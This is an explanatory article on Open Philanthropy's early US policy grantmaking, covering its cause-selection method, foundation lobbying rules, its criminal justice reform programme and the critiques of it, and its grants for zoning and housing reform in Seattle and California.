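# Why Open Philanthropy funded advocacy on housing, prisons, immigration and the economy but held back on AI policy before 2023

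## What was Open Philanthropy, and how did it choose its policy causes?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that looked for good uses of very large donations and advised its donors on which grants to make. Most of the money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. From 2014 Open Philanthropy funded policy advocacy in the United States on prisons, housing, immigration and the economy. Policy advocacy here means work to pass or block a particular law, rule or official decision. During those years it also took the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seriously, but on AI policy it funded research and training far more readily than advocacy.

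Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had no previous experience in philanthropy (Cheney, 2019, *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure*). GiveWell and Good Ventures jointly ran a side project, GiveWell Labs, which looked into politics, science and global catastrophes. By late August 2014 they had renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project, according to a note on GiveWell's *Potential U.S. policy focus areas*. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*). When it took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

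Many of the staff, including Karnofsky, belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Open Philanthropy started by comparing causes, whereas donors usually start from one they already care about.

### Three tests for a cause

Karnofsky, who later became chief executive, explained the method in two blog posts a week apart in May 2014. Government budgets and powers dwarf anything a philanthropist can supply, Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, argued, so money spent on influencing policy might do as much good per dollar as the best direct aid. He picked the United States because his staff lived there and knew whom to ask, and because of the country's size and power. He then judged each cause on three points:

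- **Importance:** how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large "victory" on policy would bring. Stopping a harmful change counted as a victory too.
- **Tractability:** the prospects of such a victory, soon or in the long run, given how entrenched the status quo is.
- **Crowdedness:** how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for similar goals, and what gaps it leaves. Later texts turn this round and speak of "neglectedness".

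A judgement of importance includes a judgement of tractability, because nobody can value a large victory without some idea of which victories are possible. Karnofsky admitted that his team could apply all three tests only at "fairly low resolution". On importance, they thought they could tell an enormous issue from a reasonable one and a reasonable one from a minor one, but they had limited confidence even in that. He therefore looked for causes that stood out clearly on one test and compared well on the other two with other causes that stood out in the same way, rather than trying to add up scores.

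A major problem could score badly on importance if it seemed unlikely that anyone could identify a change in legislation with a large expected effect on it. The lack of such a change was one reason Karnofsky set aside policy on global catastrophic risks, except climate change, in 2014. When his team knew little about possible fixes, however, they judged importance by the size of the problem and a rough intuition about what policy could do.

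### The list of May 2014

Karnofsky, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, sorted the candidates by the test on which each stood out.

He called causes with outstanding tractability "windows of opportunity", and the best of them was criminal justice reform. The American left had long objected to mass imprisonment on humanitarian grounds. The opportunity arose because incarceration was at a historic high while crime was falling and state budgets were strained, and because some conservatives now also wanted fewer prisoners, as long as public safety did not suffer. He saw a window for marijuana policy too, but expected less humanitarian benefit from legalisation. People told him the fight for same-sex marriage was "in the endgame" and another large funder would add little. Surveillance, newly prominent after Edward Snowden's leaks, seemed likely to become crowded with other funders.

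"Ambitious longshots" were causes with very high stakes and doubtful prospects. Labor mobility, meaning the freedom of people from poor countries to work in rich ones, ranked first. Moving can multiply a person's income several times, and Karnofsky cited academic estimates that enough migration could create value on the order of 50% of world GDP. He had found no other philanthropist who funded migration to reduce poverty. But American immigration politics was bitterly contested, and he conceded that the obstacles to change might be extremely strong. Macroeconomic policy ranked second, since a small number of decisions can change growth and unemployment for a whole country. He expected to fund mainly research and new proposals in this area, and to stay out of partisan fights.

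He called causes that almost nobody worked on "green fields". They included zoning, occupational licensing and incentives for organ donation. In zoning, property owners gain from limits on building and developers lobby for individual projects, but hardly anyone made the public-interest case for more construction in general. At this stage, zoning ranked below criminal justice, labor mobility and macroeconomic policy.

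Open Philanthropy passed over many of the other causes because they were already crowded. Three foundations (Gates, Broad and Walton) shaped education policy, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had made health care its major priority. Climate change drew a lot of philanthropic money, and its stakes were not clearly higher than those of the other longshots. Foreign aid already had a strong lobby. In tax policy, the main obstacle was political resistance to new taxes, which more research would not reduce. Defence policy had few advocates for restraint, but Karnofsky doubted that philanthropy could have much effect on it.

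In two cases he also worried that the work might do harm. He passed over reform of American democracy partly because the Hewlett Foundation was moving in, and partly because past attempts to reform the political system had not clearly done more good than harm. He was wary of campaigning for foreign aid to go to more cost-effective programmes because the campaign might weaken the defence of the aid budget as a whole. Sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether success would help or hurt, therefore already counted against some causes unrelated to AI in 2014.

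### What the choices rested on

Karnofsky wrote that the calculations comparing policy areas were "extremely non-robust" and arguably added little to intuition. He acknowledged that some of his team's beliefs came from intuitions they could not trace to any source. To judge the windows of opportunity, they had relied largely on impressions from conversations with generalists, people who know politics broadly and don't focus on a single issue.

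Steven Teles, a professor who had written a history of the conservative legal movement, mattered more than the other generalists. He was the only person Karnofsky had met who had studied philanthropy's role in politics at length, and GiveWell retained him as a consultant. Teles particularly emphasised criminal justice. He also supplied the argument about "rent seeking", in which existing providers, such as taxi owners, benefit from rules that keep competitors out. This was the leading example of a green field. Several judgements that seem independent therefore came partly from Teles.

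In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky wrote that he had asked Teles and others for systematic research on how often such philanthropy succeeds, and had concluded that he would not find any. He relied instead on case histories. For example, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. If it is credited with 10 million fewer smokers, it spent about $70 for each person who stopped. Karnofsky had not vetted these figures and offered them only as an illustration. He was also optimistic because total American spending on lobbying was about $3 billion a year, compared with roughly $30 billion for global health aid, so a given sum should have more effect in politics. He acknowledged that this comparison might be unfair or irrelevant.

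Published estimates were still incomplete after the priorities had firmed up. A reader commented on the March 2015 update on the GiveWell blog that several listed causes, including soil lead reduction, had no estimate of importance, and the reply confirmed that the team had not yet published any for those causes.

### The Washington convening and the first hires

On 10 November 2014 the staff presented their shortlist to a group of academics, campaigners and funders at a day-long meeting in Washington. Open Philanthropy's briefing papers, *Writeups for Nov. 10 meeting*, report between 100 and 200 conversations with experts on criminal justice, but only about 40 on labor mobility. The staff suggested a budget of $5 million to $30 million a year for criminal justice.

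The guests objected to parts of the list, according to the notes that Open Philanthropy published. They agreed that criminal justice offered an unusual political opening, but they were at best lukewarm about funding campaigns against mass incarceration, and some pointed out that other funders were already rushing in. Most felt uneasy about at least part of the labor mobility agenda, especially temporary work visas, which they feared would expose workers to exploitation. They were divided on land use, which some saw as unconnected to helping the disadvantaged, and they disliked alcohol policy. When the staff asked each person at the end which cause to work on, macroeconomic stabilisation and income security (such as minimum wages and family leave) drew the most support.

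Open Philanthropy followed some of this advice. It dropped alcohol policy within a year, after its own analysis of alcohol taxes, and kept macroeconomic policy near the top of its list. It also kept labor mobility and land use, although the people in the room had been uneasy or divided about them. It did not reject a cause solely because informed people warned that the policy might hurt those it was supposed to help.

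Open Philanthropy originally planned to make substantial commitments to a few causes in 2014. In March 2015, Karnofsky's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* replaced that plan with a longer list of causes and a simpler target of being in the late stages of at least one "big bet" within six months. A big bet meant a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. Criminal justice, factory farming and macroeconomic policy were the first priorities for hiring a specialist. Labor mobility and land use came second because so few people and organisations shared the funder's aims in those areas that Karnofsky did not see enough work for a full-time job. He also expected like-minded grantees to be hard to find, because the emerging mix of priorities did not fit any standard American political platform, whether progressive, libertarian or conservative.

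By September two people had accepted jobs, one more than the target. Karnofsky reported that Chloe Cockburn had started in late August as head of the criminal justice work and that Lewis Bollard would lead the work on farm animals once his visa came through. Alexander Berger, who ran U.S. policy, was to look for grants on immigration and land use in the time left over from that role.

### Hits-based giving

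*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016), an essay on the Open Philanthropy website, gave the fullest defence of funding work on such thin evidence, though it appeared after most of these decisions. It compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Karnofsky would consider two $1 million grants equally good if one were certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because the expected value of the second is also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000). He was open to projects more than 90% likely to fail if the potential gain was large enough.

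Several common rules of prudence do not apply on this view. A funder that demands strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored, and attempts to influence policy are hard to test in advance anyway. Deferring to experts or avoiding controversy would also screen out neglected causes. Karnofsky gave macroeconomic policy as an example of a cause that was attractive partly because it was so hard to explain. His historical cases were the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and, from Teles's book, the conservative legal movement. He acknowledged that these cases might reflect survivorship bias, and he had chosen them for the size of their impact, leaving aside whether it was good.

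The arithmetic above treats no change as the worst outcome, but a law can also make matters worse. Karnofsky addressed that risk separately, saying that a funder should ask how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and use the answer to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. Hits-based giving therefore left Open Philanthropy much freer to fund advocacy that would probably fail than advocacy that might do harm.

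### How a foundation may pay for advocacy

Good Ventures Foundation files its tax return as a private foundation. The US tax agency, the IRS, levies excise taxes on what private foundations spend on lobbying or political campaigns, but nonpartisan analysis, study and research do not count as lobbying under this rule.

A foundation may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, so long as it does not earmark the money for influencing legislation. In an IRS example from *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells its funder that it spends an insubstantial part of its effort on changing state mental health laws. The grant is not subject to the tax even if the charity later uses it for that lobbying.

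The other route is a grant for a specific project that includes some lobbying. Here too the foundation must not earmark the money for lobbying, and, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, its grants to the project in a given year must not exceed the project's budget for activities other than lobbying. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide for funders, explains that project grants don't have to forbid lobbying, contrary to popular belief. These rules are the same for every subject of advocacy, so they restricted grants on AI no more than grants on prisons.

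A "social welfare organisation" under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby openly. It is not subject to the excise tax on private foundations, but its donors get no tax deduction. The 2014 briefing papers already mentioned "some 501(c)(4) spending" on criminal justice. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) that awards grants on the staff's recommendation. According to the directory Grantable, the fund's money can be used for direct and grassroots lobbying. The fund's tax filings, which ProPublica collects, go back to 2016.

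## What did it fund in criminal justice reform, and what came of it?

Criminal justice was the first area of American policy for which Open Philanthropy hired a full-time specialist. In 2012 prisons and jails in the United States held about 2.2 million people, a larger share of the population than in almost any other country. Falling crime, tight state budgets and conservative interest had opened the window for reform that Karnofsky described. Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* (May 2014) added that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007, with support from the Pew Charitable Trusts' Public Safety Performance Project and the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance. The staff knew of no equally important policy cause with a comparable run of new laws. They guessed that a state could cut its prison population by about 10% in the near term without making the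 public less safe.

Open Philanthropy's staff especially liked the ideas of two academics, Mark Kleiman and Angela Hawken, who argued that quick and certain punishments deter better than long and unlikely ones. In Hawaii's HOPE programme, a judge had people on probation tested for drugs at random. Anyone who failed went to jail at once for a few days, instead of losing probation altogether. In a government-funded trial, participants were reportedly 55% less likely to have been arrested for a new crime after a year, though the staff had not vetted this result. If such schemes worked, they could reduce both crime and imprisonment.

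Open Philanthropy's *Criminal justice reform* (2014), the staff's briefing paper for the November convening, set the goal of "reducing both crime rates and rates of unnecessary incarceration". The staff expected crime to rise somewhat if the number of prisoners fell substantially and nothing else changed. They also warned that reform would be hard to sustain if crime went up for any reason, so they wanted to pay for research on preventing crime as well as for campaigns.

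Open Philanthropy later stopped using a lower crime rate as a measure of success. Its *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy*, whose core it approved in spring 2016 and which it last updated in December 2019, measures success by the reduction in incarceration. Chloe Cockburn, who led the programme, regarded a 25% cut in a state's incarceration over ten years as about the most impressive win she could expect. She still cared about safety. She thought long sentences often made communities less safe, and she backed groups that spoke for crime survivors.

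### Where the money went

The first large grant, $3 million in July 2014, went to Pew's Public Safety Performance Project, which worked with state leaders on new legislation. Cockburn joined in August 2015 from the American Civil Liberties Union, where she had run the national office's support for state campaigns against mass incarceration. Under her, most of the money went to groups that pressured officials from outside government. Her team wrote in 2019 that it had not funded Pew or similar partners of government. That statement is consistent with the record only because the Pew grant was made before the team existed.

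The Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns for changes in state law and organises crime survivors from the places with the most imprisonment, received $3 million in June 2016 and another $10 million in 2019. Other grants paid for grassroots organising, often by former prisoners or their families. In 2019 these included $4.2 million for the Texas Organizing Project, $3 million for the Essie Justice Group, which organises women with relatives in prison, and $2.25 million for a national council of current and former women prisoners. Some grants were much smaller, such as the $150,000 that Good Ventures lists for a project called Texas Advocates for Justice. The team also funded the American Conservative Union Foundation.

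**Ballot measures** let reformers bypass legislatures. In 2014 Tuna and Moskovitz helped fund California's Proposition 47, which reduced some drug and theft felonies to misdemeanours. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $750,000 to the campaign for the Reform L.A. Jails measure.

The work on **prosecutors** was more unusual, as few other foundations put much money into the subject. American prosecutors decide whom to charge and with what, most answer to voters, and they were often the strongest opponents of lighter sentencing laws. The legal scholar John Pfaff attributed most of the growth in imprisonment to prosecutors filing more felony charges, and Cockburn found his analysis compelling. In 2014 the staff had considered research, training, scorecards for candidates and campaigns against particular prosecutors, on the theory that prosecutors would behave differently in office if they feared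 losing an election. The staff conceded that they did not know whether anything they paid for would have that effect.

The grants that followed mostly paid for what the funder called "prosecutorial accountability". They included $85,000 for the Workers Center for Racial Justice in Chicago and, according to a Good Ventures list, $150,000 for the People's Lobby Education Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Forward Justice* describes a $75,000 grant that paid for two organisers in North Carolina and for public education about prosecutors in two counties. Color of Change, a racial justice group, received $2.5 million for campaigns on prosecutors and for work around the film *Just Mercy*.

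Cockburn's strategy emphasised outside research less than the 2014 plan did, but her team funded the Prison Policy Initiative, which collects data on incarceration.

Published totals for the programme differ because they count different things. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) gives a total of more than $130 million over six years, before a final grant of about $50 million. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) counts $199.6 million in the grants database from 2013 to 2021, including the final grant. *With More Donors on Board* (Inside Philanthropy, 2021) gives more than $250 million, which also covers money that the team advised other donors on. From 2017 the budget was about $25 million a year, near the top of the range staff had suggested in 2014. Cockburn's team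 guessed that private funders together spent about $250 million a year on reducing adult incarceration, which would make Open Philanthropy's share roughly a tenth.

### Would fewer prisoners mean more crime?

About when Cockburn joined, Open Philanthropy asked David Roodman, a senior researcher on its staff, to find out whether the reforms its grantees sought might harm people by increasing crime. His review, *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017), covered about three dozen studies. It included only randomised experiments and "quasi-experiments", in which similar people receive different sentences because of some accident of the system, such as which judge hears a case. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data and computer code for eight of the studies and reran them. He found serious problems with the methods in seven and changed his interpretation of four.

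Roodman divided prison's effects on crime into those before, during and after a sentence. The threat of prison may deter people from committing crimes. While they are in prison, they cannot commit crimes outside. After release, they may be more or less likely to offend than if they had stayed free.

He found that longer sentences deter little crime. The two studies he could check implied that a sentence 10% longer reduces crime by about 1%, and his reanalysis cast doubt on even that. Locking people up did prevent crime while it lasted. He estimated that after California moved in 2011 to reduce the confinement of people convicted of less serious offences, each year of confinement avoided led to 6.7 more property crimes. But more time inside usually led to more crime after release. In Washington, D.C., drug defendants who happened to come before harsher judges were at least as likely to be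 rearrested within four years as those who came before lenient ones, even though they had spent more of those years in prison. Four of the five studies that measured both effects in one place found that the increase in crime after release at least cancelled out the earlier reduction.

Roodman's best estimate was therefore that modestly reducing imprisonment would have no net effect on crime outside prison. He was unsure of this, and he worked out the strongest opposing case, in which he accepted that prison mildly deters crime and put aside his criticisms of studies that found no harmful aftereffects. Under those assumptions, releasing people raises crime, and the question is whether the benefits are worth it.

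Roodman put the benefits at $92,000 for each year of imprisonment avoided. Of this, $50,000 was the value of a year's liberty, which he set at half the value of a healthy year of life. Another $26,000 was the saving on running prisons, after subtracting the food and other services that prisoners receive. The rest was earnings. The cost of the extra crime came to $27,000 by one method (or $22,000 in his summary, *Reasonable Doubt*) and $92,000 by another. In the worst case, then, society would break even. Most of the gap between the two methods came from burglary, which cost $1,700 per offence in the first and $32,000 in the second. The higher figure came from surveys of what people would pay for a 10% cut in crime, and Roodman distrusted it because most Americans do not know how much crime there is near them.

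This was an internal review of the funder's own programme, and Cockburn was among those who commented on drafts, but Roodman published the data and code so outsiders could check his work. The more serious limitation is that he studied small changes over a few years. Sempere gave the review almost no weight as evidence about sweeping reform, because much lighter punishment might change how people decide whether to commit crime over a generation, and short experiments would miss that.

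Open Philanthropy started making grants well before it had Roodman's answer. Roodman defended this by arguing that people must act on incomplete information and can keep investigating while they act. The review appeared two years into the programme, so an unfavourable result would have come after Open Philanthropy had committed tens of millions of dollars. Even so, Open Philanthropy had a specific policy whose effects it could look up, and it paid someone to look for evidence that the policy was harmful.

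### The rising bar and the exit

The programme ended because other causes came to look better. Open Philanthropy's early standard was to fund only work that did more good than giving the same money to very poor people through GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity. The average American had about 100 times the income of a GiveDirectly recipient. If doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to the recipient as to the average American, so a grant that helped Americans had to produce at least $100 of benefit per dollar spent. Staff called this the "100x bar".

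Open Philanthropy valued preventing a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000. A $1 million grant had to prevent at least 2,000 years of imprisonment, after discounting for the chance of failure and the share of credit due to others.

*GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (Berger, July 2019) explained why this bar now looked too low. GiveWell kept finding health charities that still needed money and that it rated 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The standard was therefore closer to 1,000x, which meant the same $1 million would have to prevent 20,000 years of imprisonment. Open Philanthropy looked back at 33 large grants in U.S. policy and science for which staff had made rough cost-effectiveness estimates in advance. All of them passed 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x. The estimates were probably too generous, since programme officers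 made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

Cockburn said in a 2020 interview that she could show a return of about 250x for her programme. She believed the true figure was nearer 1,000x, because the political moment was unusual and a year out of jail might be worth $250,000. The choice of values matters less than it seems, since her 250x would have risen to about 460x at most if the staff had used Roodman's $92,000 for every year of imprisonment avoided.

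Berger did not announce a rapid change. He argued that one or two great successes could still justify the whole portfolio, and that policy work taught the organisation things it could not learn from funding bed nets. On 16 November 2021 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and moved Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman to a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million in seed funding over three and a half years, a figure it later updated to $52 million. Five other donors committed $39 million. Robinson and Berger said the main reason for closing the programme was that aid to poor countries was more cost-effective, but that they still thought criminal justice reform was important and underfunded.

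### Sempere's critique and the funder's reply

Sempere thought Open Philanthropy should have seen this sooner. He modelled a national campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion, with a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25% to 75%, 5 to 50 years sooner than it would otherwise happen. He then compared the campaign's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, with that of other uses of the money.

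| Use of the money | Range, dollars per QALY | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide prison reform | 1,300–290,000 | 8,160 |
| Campaign to close Rikers, a New York City jail | 200–19,000 | 837 |
| GiveDirectly | 160–2,700 | 690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 90–800 | 245 |

His first version put the average for nationwide reform at $76,000. Readers pointed out that he had averaged the ratios of cost to benefit, which lets scenarios with tiny benefits dominate the result, instead of dividing the average cost by the average benefit. Correcting this cut the estimate to about a ninth. Reform still looked roughly 33 times as expensive as malaria nets, but his example of a well-chosen campaign was now close in cost-effectiveness to GiveDirectly, the standard Open Philanthropy had used when it started.

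Much of the remaining gap depends on guesses about politics. In the discussion under *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, a commenter who had worked on reform and disclosed receiving Open Philanthropy money suggested a cost of $500 million to $5 billion and a 5% to 50% chance of success. With those numbers, reform would be about 20 times cheaper, at around $400 per QALY, which is more cost-effective than cash transfers. Neither set of guesses had much evidence behind it. Sempere's model also left out any change in crime and the money saved on prisons, and he considered these omissions among its weakest parts.

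His complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. By his count, about half of the $200 million came after Berger's 2019 post. He suspected that a spike in grants that year was a parting gift, and that the seed money for Just Impact was another. Open Philanthropy answered that the spike came from its bookkeeping, which records a multi-year grant in full in the year it is made. Actual spending against the budget in 2019 was $24 million. It had also deliberately wound the programme down slowly, since grantees and good staff will not commit to a funder that may leave without warning, and it lacked the staff time to arrange a cheaper exit. These reasons explain the pattern of spending, but in giving them Open Philanthropy also conceded that some of the money went to work below its bar for funding.

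Sempere remained unsure why Open Philanthropy had funded criminal justice reform. Staff told him that rough calculations, the value of learning and the chance to influence other donors had mattered most, while some outsiders suspected that the donors' progressive politics had been a motive.

### What changed in prisons and in politics

Open Philanthropy published little by which to judge the results. In its review of 2019, it reported "hints of impact" in criminal justice but had no evaluation ready to publish. When they announced the exit, Robinson and Berger credited Cockburn's team with influencing the field's priorities, attracting major donors and contributing to "some notable wins", which they did not name.

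One commenter on Sempere's review noted that the national incarceration rate fell by 20% between 2008 and 2019, but much of that period came before the programme, and nobody has separated the programme's effect from those of falling crime and other funders' work. Reformers got less from the bipartisan opening in Congress than they had hoped. Another commenter recalled that the First Step Act, a compromise bill of limited scope, didn't pass until the end of 2018, and thought Open Philanthropy had been wrong to expect that a small push would be enough. The same commenter credited reformers with much more progress in states and cities, where the programme had concentrated its money.

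Some of its grantees were also a poor fit for a strategy that had started from conservative support. A critic in the same discussion objected that Color of Change listed dismantling "right-wing and white nationalist infrastructure" among its aims. A member of Open Philanthropy's grants team replied that the grant's legal terms limited the money to prosecutors and the film. Others doubted that such limits achieve much, because a group can move its own money to whatever the grant does not cover.

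Reform prosecutors then faced a backlash. In June 2022, seven months after Open Philanthropy left the field, San Francisco voters recalled their district attorney, Chesa Boudin, whose opponents blamed him for crime in the city. The recall showed that a reform prosecutor could lose office over crime whether or not his policies had caused any, and the evidence against Boudin's policies was disputed. Sempere had cited San Francisco as a place where lighter punishment led to more crime. A commenter replied that reported shoplifting fell from 2019 to 2020 and that Boudin's office filed charges at a higher rate in 2021 than in 2019. Sempere added a note pointing readers to the objection.

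Other reform funders felt the change too. In *A Criminal Justice Reform Funder Expands its Footprint, State by State*, Zamora, of the Just Trust, a separate fund, said that swings in politics and crime inevitably affect reform, and that funders should support front-line groups through the bad years. Open Philanthropy had set out to reduce crime as well as imprisonment, but the commenter who had offered the more hopeful odds thought it had neglected the first aim, which had probably made the whole effort easier to attack.

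## What did it fund on housing rules and immigration, where few groups shared its aims?

Open Philanthropy found hardly any groups that shared its aims in land use and labor mobility, whereas in criminal justice it could choose among many established ones. According to the March 2015 update on GiveWell's blog, it planned to spend little staff time on these two causes, keep in touch with the few people involved, and do much more if a large opportunity appeared. In practice, it funded new groups and helped them find each other, as it also did in AI.

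The arguments for housing and immigration reform rest on the same economics. People earn more in places where workers produce more, but rules keep many of them from moving there. Zoning makes housing in San Francisco too expensive for many Americans, and visa limits keep many Haitians from entering the United States.

### How zoning raises housing costs

American cities limit what owners may build on their land, often including the total floor area. When more people want to live in a city and builders cannot add enough homes, prices rise. The economists Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks estimated the effect by comparing the sale price of a house with the cost of building it plus the price of the land. Without limits, competition between builders would close the gap between the two, so any remaining gap works like a tax.

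Coefficient Giving's early cause report *Land Use Reform* relied heavily on their figures. The "zoning tax" was 53% of the value of an average house in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles, 22% in Washington, 19% in Boston and 12% in New York. In most other cities it was close to zero.

Tenants in those five areas paid about $120 billion a year in rent, and the staff estimated the tax on them at roughly $30 billion. That money goes to landlords, so it is not a loss to society. Society loses when homes go unbuilt even though people would pay more for them than they cost to build. The staff guessed that this "deadweight loss" was around $100 billion in the five areas. *Land use reform*, an online summary from Effective Altruism Concepts, gives the figure as $100 billion a year, but the staff derived it from the total value of the housing stock, which suggests a one-off sum.

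Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti had estimated in a working paper that the restrictions cut national output by far more, over $2 trillion a year, because they stop workers from moving to the most productive cities. The staff treated this as an upper bound, since gains of that size would require most of the American workforce to move to a few regions.

Few people campaigned to change housing rules, even though so much was at stake. Homeowners have a strong reason to resist new building, because scarcity protects the value of what is often their largest asset, and they vote in the city that decides. Renters gain only a little from any one new building. People who would move to the city if rents fell live elsewhere and can't vote in its elections. Large foundations that paid for housing work mostly favoured subsidised homes.

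Even so, they thought the cause unusually tractable for its importance. Opponents were strong in particular neighbourhoods but were not organised more widely. Writers on the left and the right supported reform, and developers, building workers and public employee unions all stood to gain from growth. Winning reform in a few metropolitan areas would bring most of the benefit. Donors would not have to pay for the homes, because private firms would build them once the rules allowed it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Housing Policy Reform*.

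The staff were much less sure what to do. A city could allow denser building, or adopt a "zoning budget", an overall target for new homes, so that a restriction in one neighbourhood would require more building in another. A state could take some decisions away from its cities. After about a dozen conversations, the staff had no strong view on which change, or which kind of grant, would help most. They could go ahead anyway because every option led towards more homes in expensive cities, which they were confident would do good.

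### From a meeting in Washington to a movement

In September 2015, Open Philanthropy made one of its first housing grants, giving $97,865 to the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank (*Urban Institute — Land Use Convening*). The institute was to study what held back building in the region, then bring officials, builders, academics and campaigners together for a day. Open Philanthropy's staff worried in advance that the project might be too academic to change anything.

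The meeting took place in March 2016. The staff thought it was well run and noticed that the participants agreed on a good deal, but no proposal they wanted to fund came out of it. They concluded that open advocacy might work better in the region and decided not to prioritise similar projects elsewhere. Open Philanthropy first tried research and convening on housing, spent less than $100,000 on them, and moved on within a year.

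By then Open Philanthropy was already funding advocacy in Seattle. In October 2015 it recommended $400,000 over two years for the Sightline Institute, a local sustainability think tank. A 28-member committee appointed by the mayor had agreed on a "grand bargain" that would let developers build more densely but require every new development to include some below-market homes for people on lower incomes. The deal broke a stalemate between developers and affordable-housing advocates over fees on new construction. Unions, business groups and social justice campaigners all backed it.

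The city council still had to enact the plan, and some neighbourhood groups opposed it. Sightline would hire a researcher, write articles, and find out which messages persuaded people. If the plan passed, Sightline would publicise the story nationally so that other cities might copy the coalition. The staff acknowledged that Sightline's work might make no difference, and that the final reforms might not match their own priorities. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with another $350,000.

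Local campaigners were meanwhile starting to call themselves YIMBYs, for "yes in my backyard". Open Philanthropy supported their first three national conferences, in Boulder, Oakland and Boston between 2016 and 2018, according to its *Sightline Institute — YIMBYtown (2022)*.

In April 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for California YIMBY, a new group that lobbied for state laws. The money came from a 501(c)(4) organisation. Earlier grantees had founded the group after sponsoring a 2017 law that strengthened California's Housing Accountability Act, which limits cities' power to reject housing projects. Open Philanthropy's staff had learned from criminal justice that campaigners could win statewide victories without enormous resources. They also reasoned that a campaign in a city like Palo Alto or Cupertino would have to be 500 to 1,000 times easier than a statewide one to be worth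 as much, because such cities each permitted about 100 to 200 homes a year, against roughly 100,000 in the whole state.

The staff called the grant "unusually risky", partly because new organisations often struggle to hire the right people and grow. They still followed it with $350,000 later in 2018, $2 million in 2019 and, as Open Philanthropy reported, $2.6 million in 2021. Another $200,000 paid for early planning of a possible ballot measure. California YIMBY received about $5.7 million in all. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 to YIMBY Law, a new group that went to court to make cities comply with state housing laws.

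### What one new home is worth

Open Philanthropy's staff valued each new home in coastal California in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)* lists their assumptions. About a third of the benefit came from lower rents. A rent cut only moves money from landlords to tenants, but the staff counted it as a gain because they assumed that an extra dollar matters less to richer people and that landlords have two to three times the income of their tenants. To estimate the fall in rents, they used a figure of 0.58% more demand for housing for every 1% drop in price, which implies that 1% more homes would lower prices by about 1.7%.

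The other two thirds came from higher earnings for people who could move to a high-wage area or avoid being forced out of one. For this part of the estimate, the staff assumed that people earn more because they live in San Francisco, not because the city attracts people who would earn more anywhere. They called this a strong assumption but thought recent evidence supported it. They counted benefits for ten years.

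If each extra home is valued at $200,000, the $2 million grant would meet Open Philanthropy's original 100x bar if it led to 1,000 extra homes, about 1% of the homes California permits in a year. Meeting the higher 2019 bar would require 10,000 extra homes. Either number would be a lot for one grant to cause, but a single state law could plausibly add that many.

### The laws and their effects

Coefficient Giving credits its grantees with a part in several reforms. California and Seattle made it easier to add a small second home to a plot, and Washington state passed bills supporting these homes and "middle housing" such as duplexes. California also allowed housing along commercial streets and ended parking requirements near public transport. In New York, the grantee Open New York helped to pass "City of Yes", which *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025)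 describes as the largest change to the city's zoning since 1961. The city's planning department expects it to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, but policymakers think New York needs hundreds of thousands.

Politicians did become more willing to allow denser housing. In 2018 a California bill to allow small apartment buildings near major transit stops failed in committee after tenant groups, the Sierra Club, homeowners' associations and the mayor of Los Angeles opposed it. Seven years later the state passed a similar law, SB 79. The Argument's *Why is it so hard for liberals to take the W?*, a 2026 opinion article by a supporter of the movement, lists comparable laws in Washington, Colorado, Massachusetts, Utah and Connecticut.

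It is less clear that California's laws have produced many homes. YIMBY Law, which wanted the laws to work, found in 2025 that several had had little or no effect on supply. Legislators had hoped that one of these would turn failing strip malls into apartments, so it is one of the commercial-street reforms that Coefficient Giving counts as a success. The journalist Rogé Karma concluded that legislators had added new barriers while removing old ones because they tried to satisfy every interest.

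The best evidence that zoning reform can work comes from Auckland, New Zealand, which in 2016 allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land. Economists detected no significant effect for two years, but within six years the change had led to 43,500 additional building permits, and rents were about 28% lower than they would otherwise have been. The Argument cites this delay in reply to complaints that housing starts in California had not risen six months after SB 79. The reply is fair for SB 79, but the delay is a weaker defense of the older laws that YIMBY Law studied. Auckland's reform was also unusually broad.

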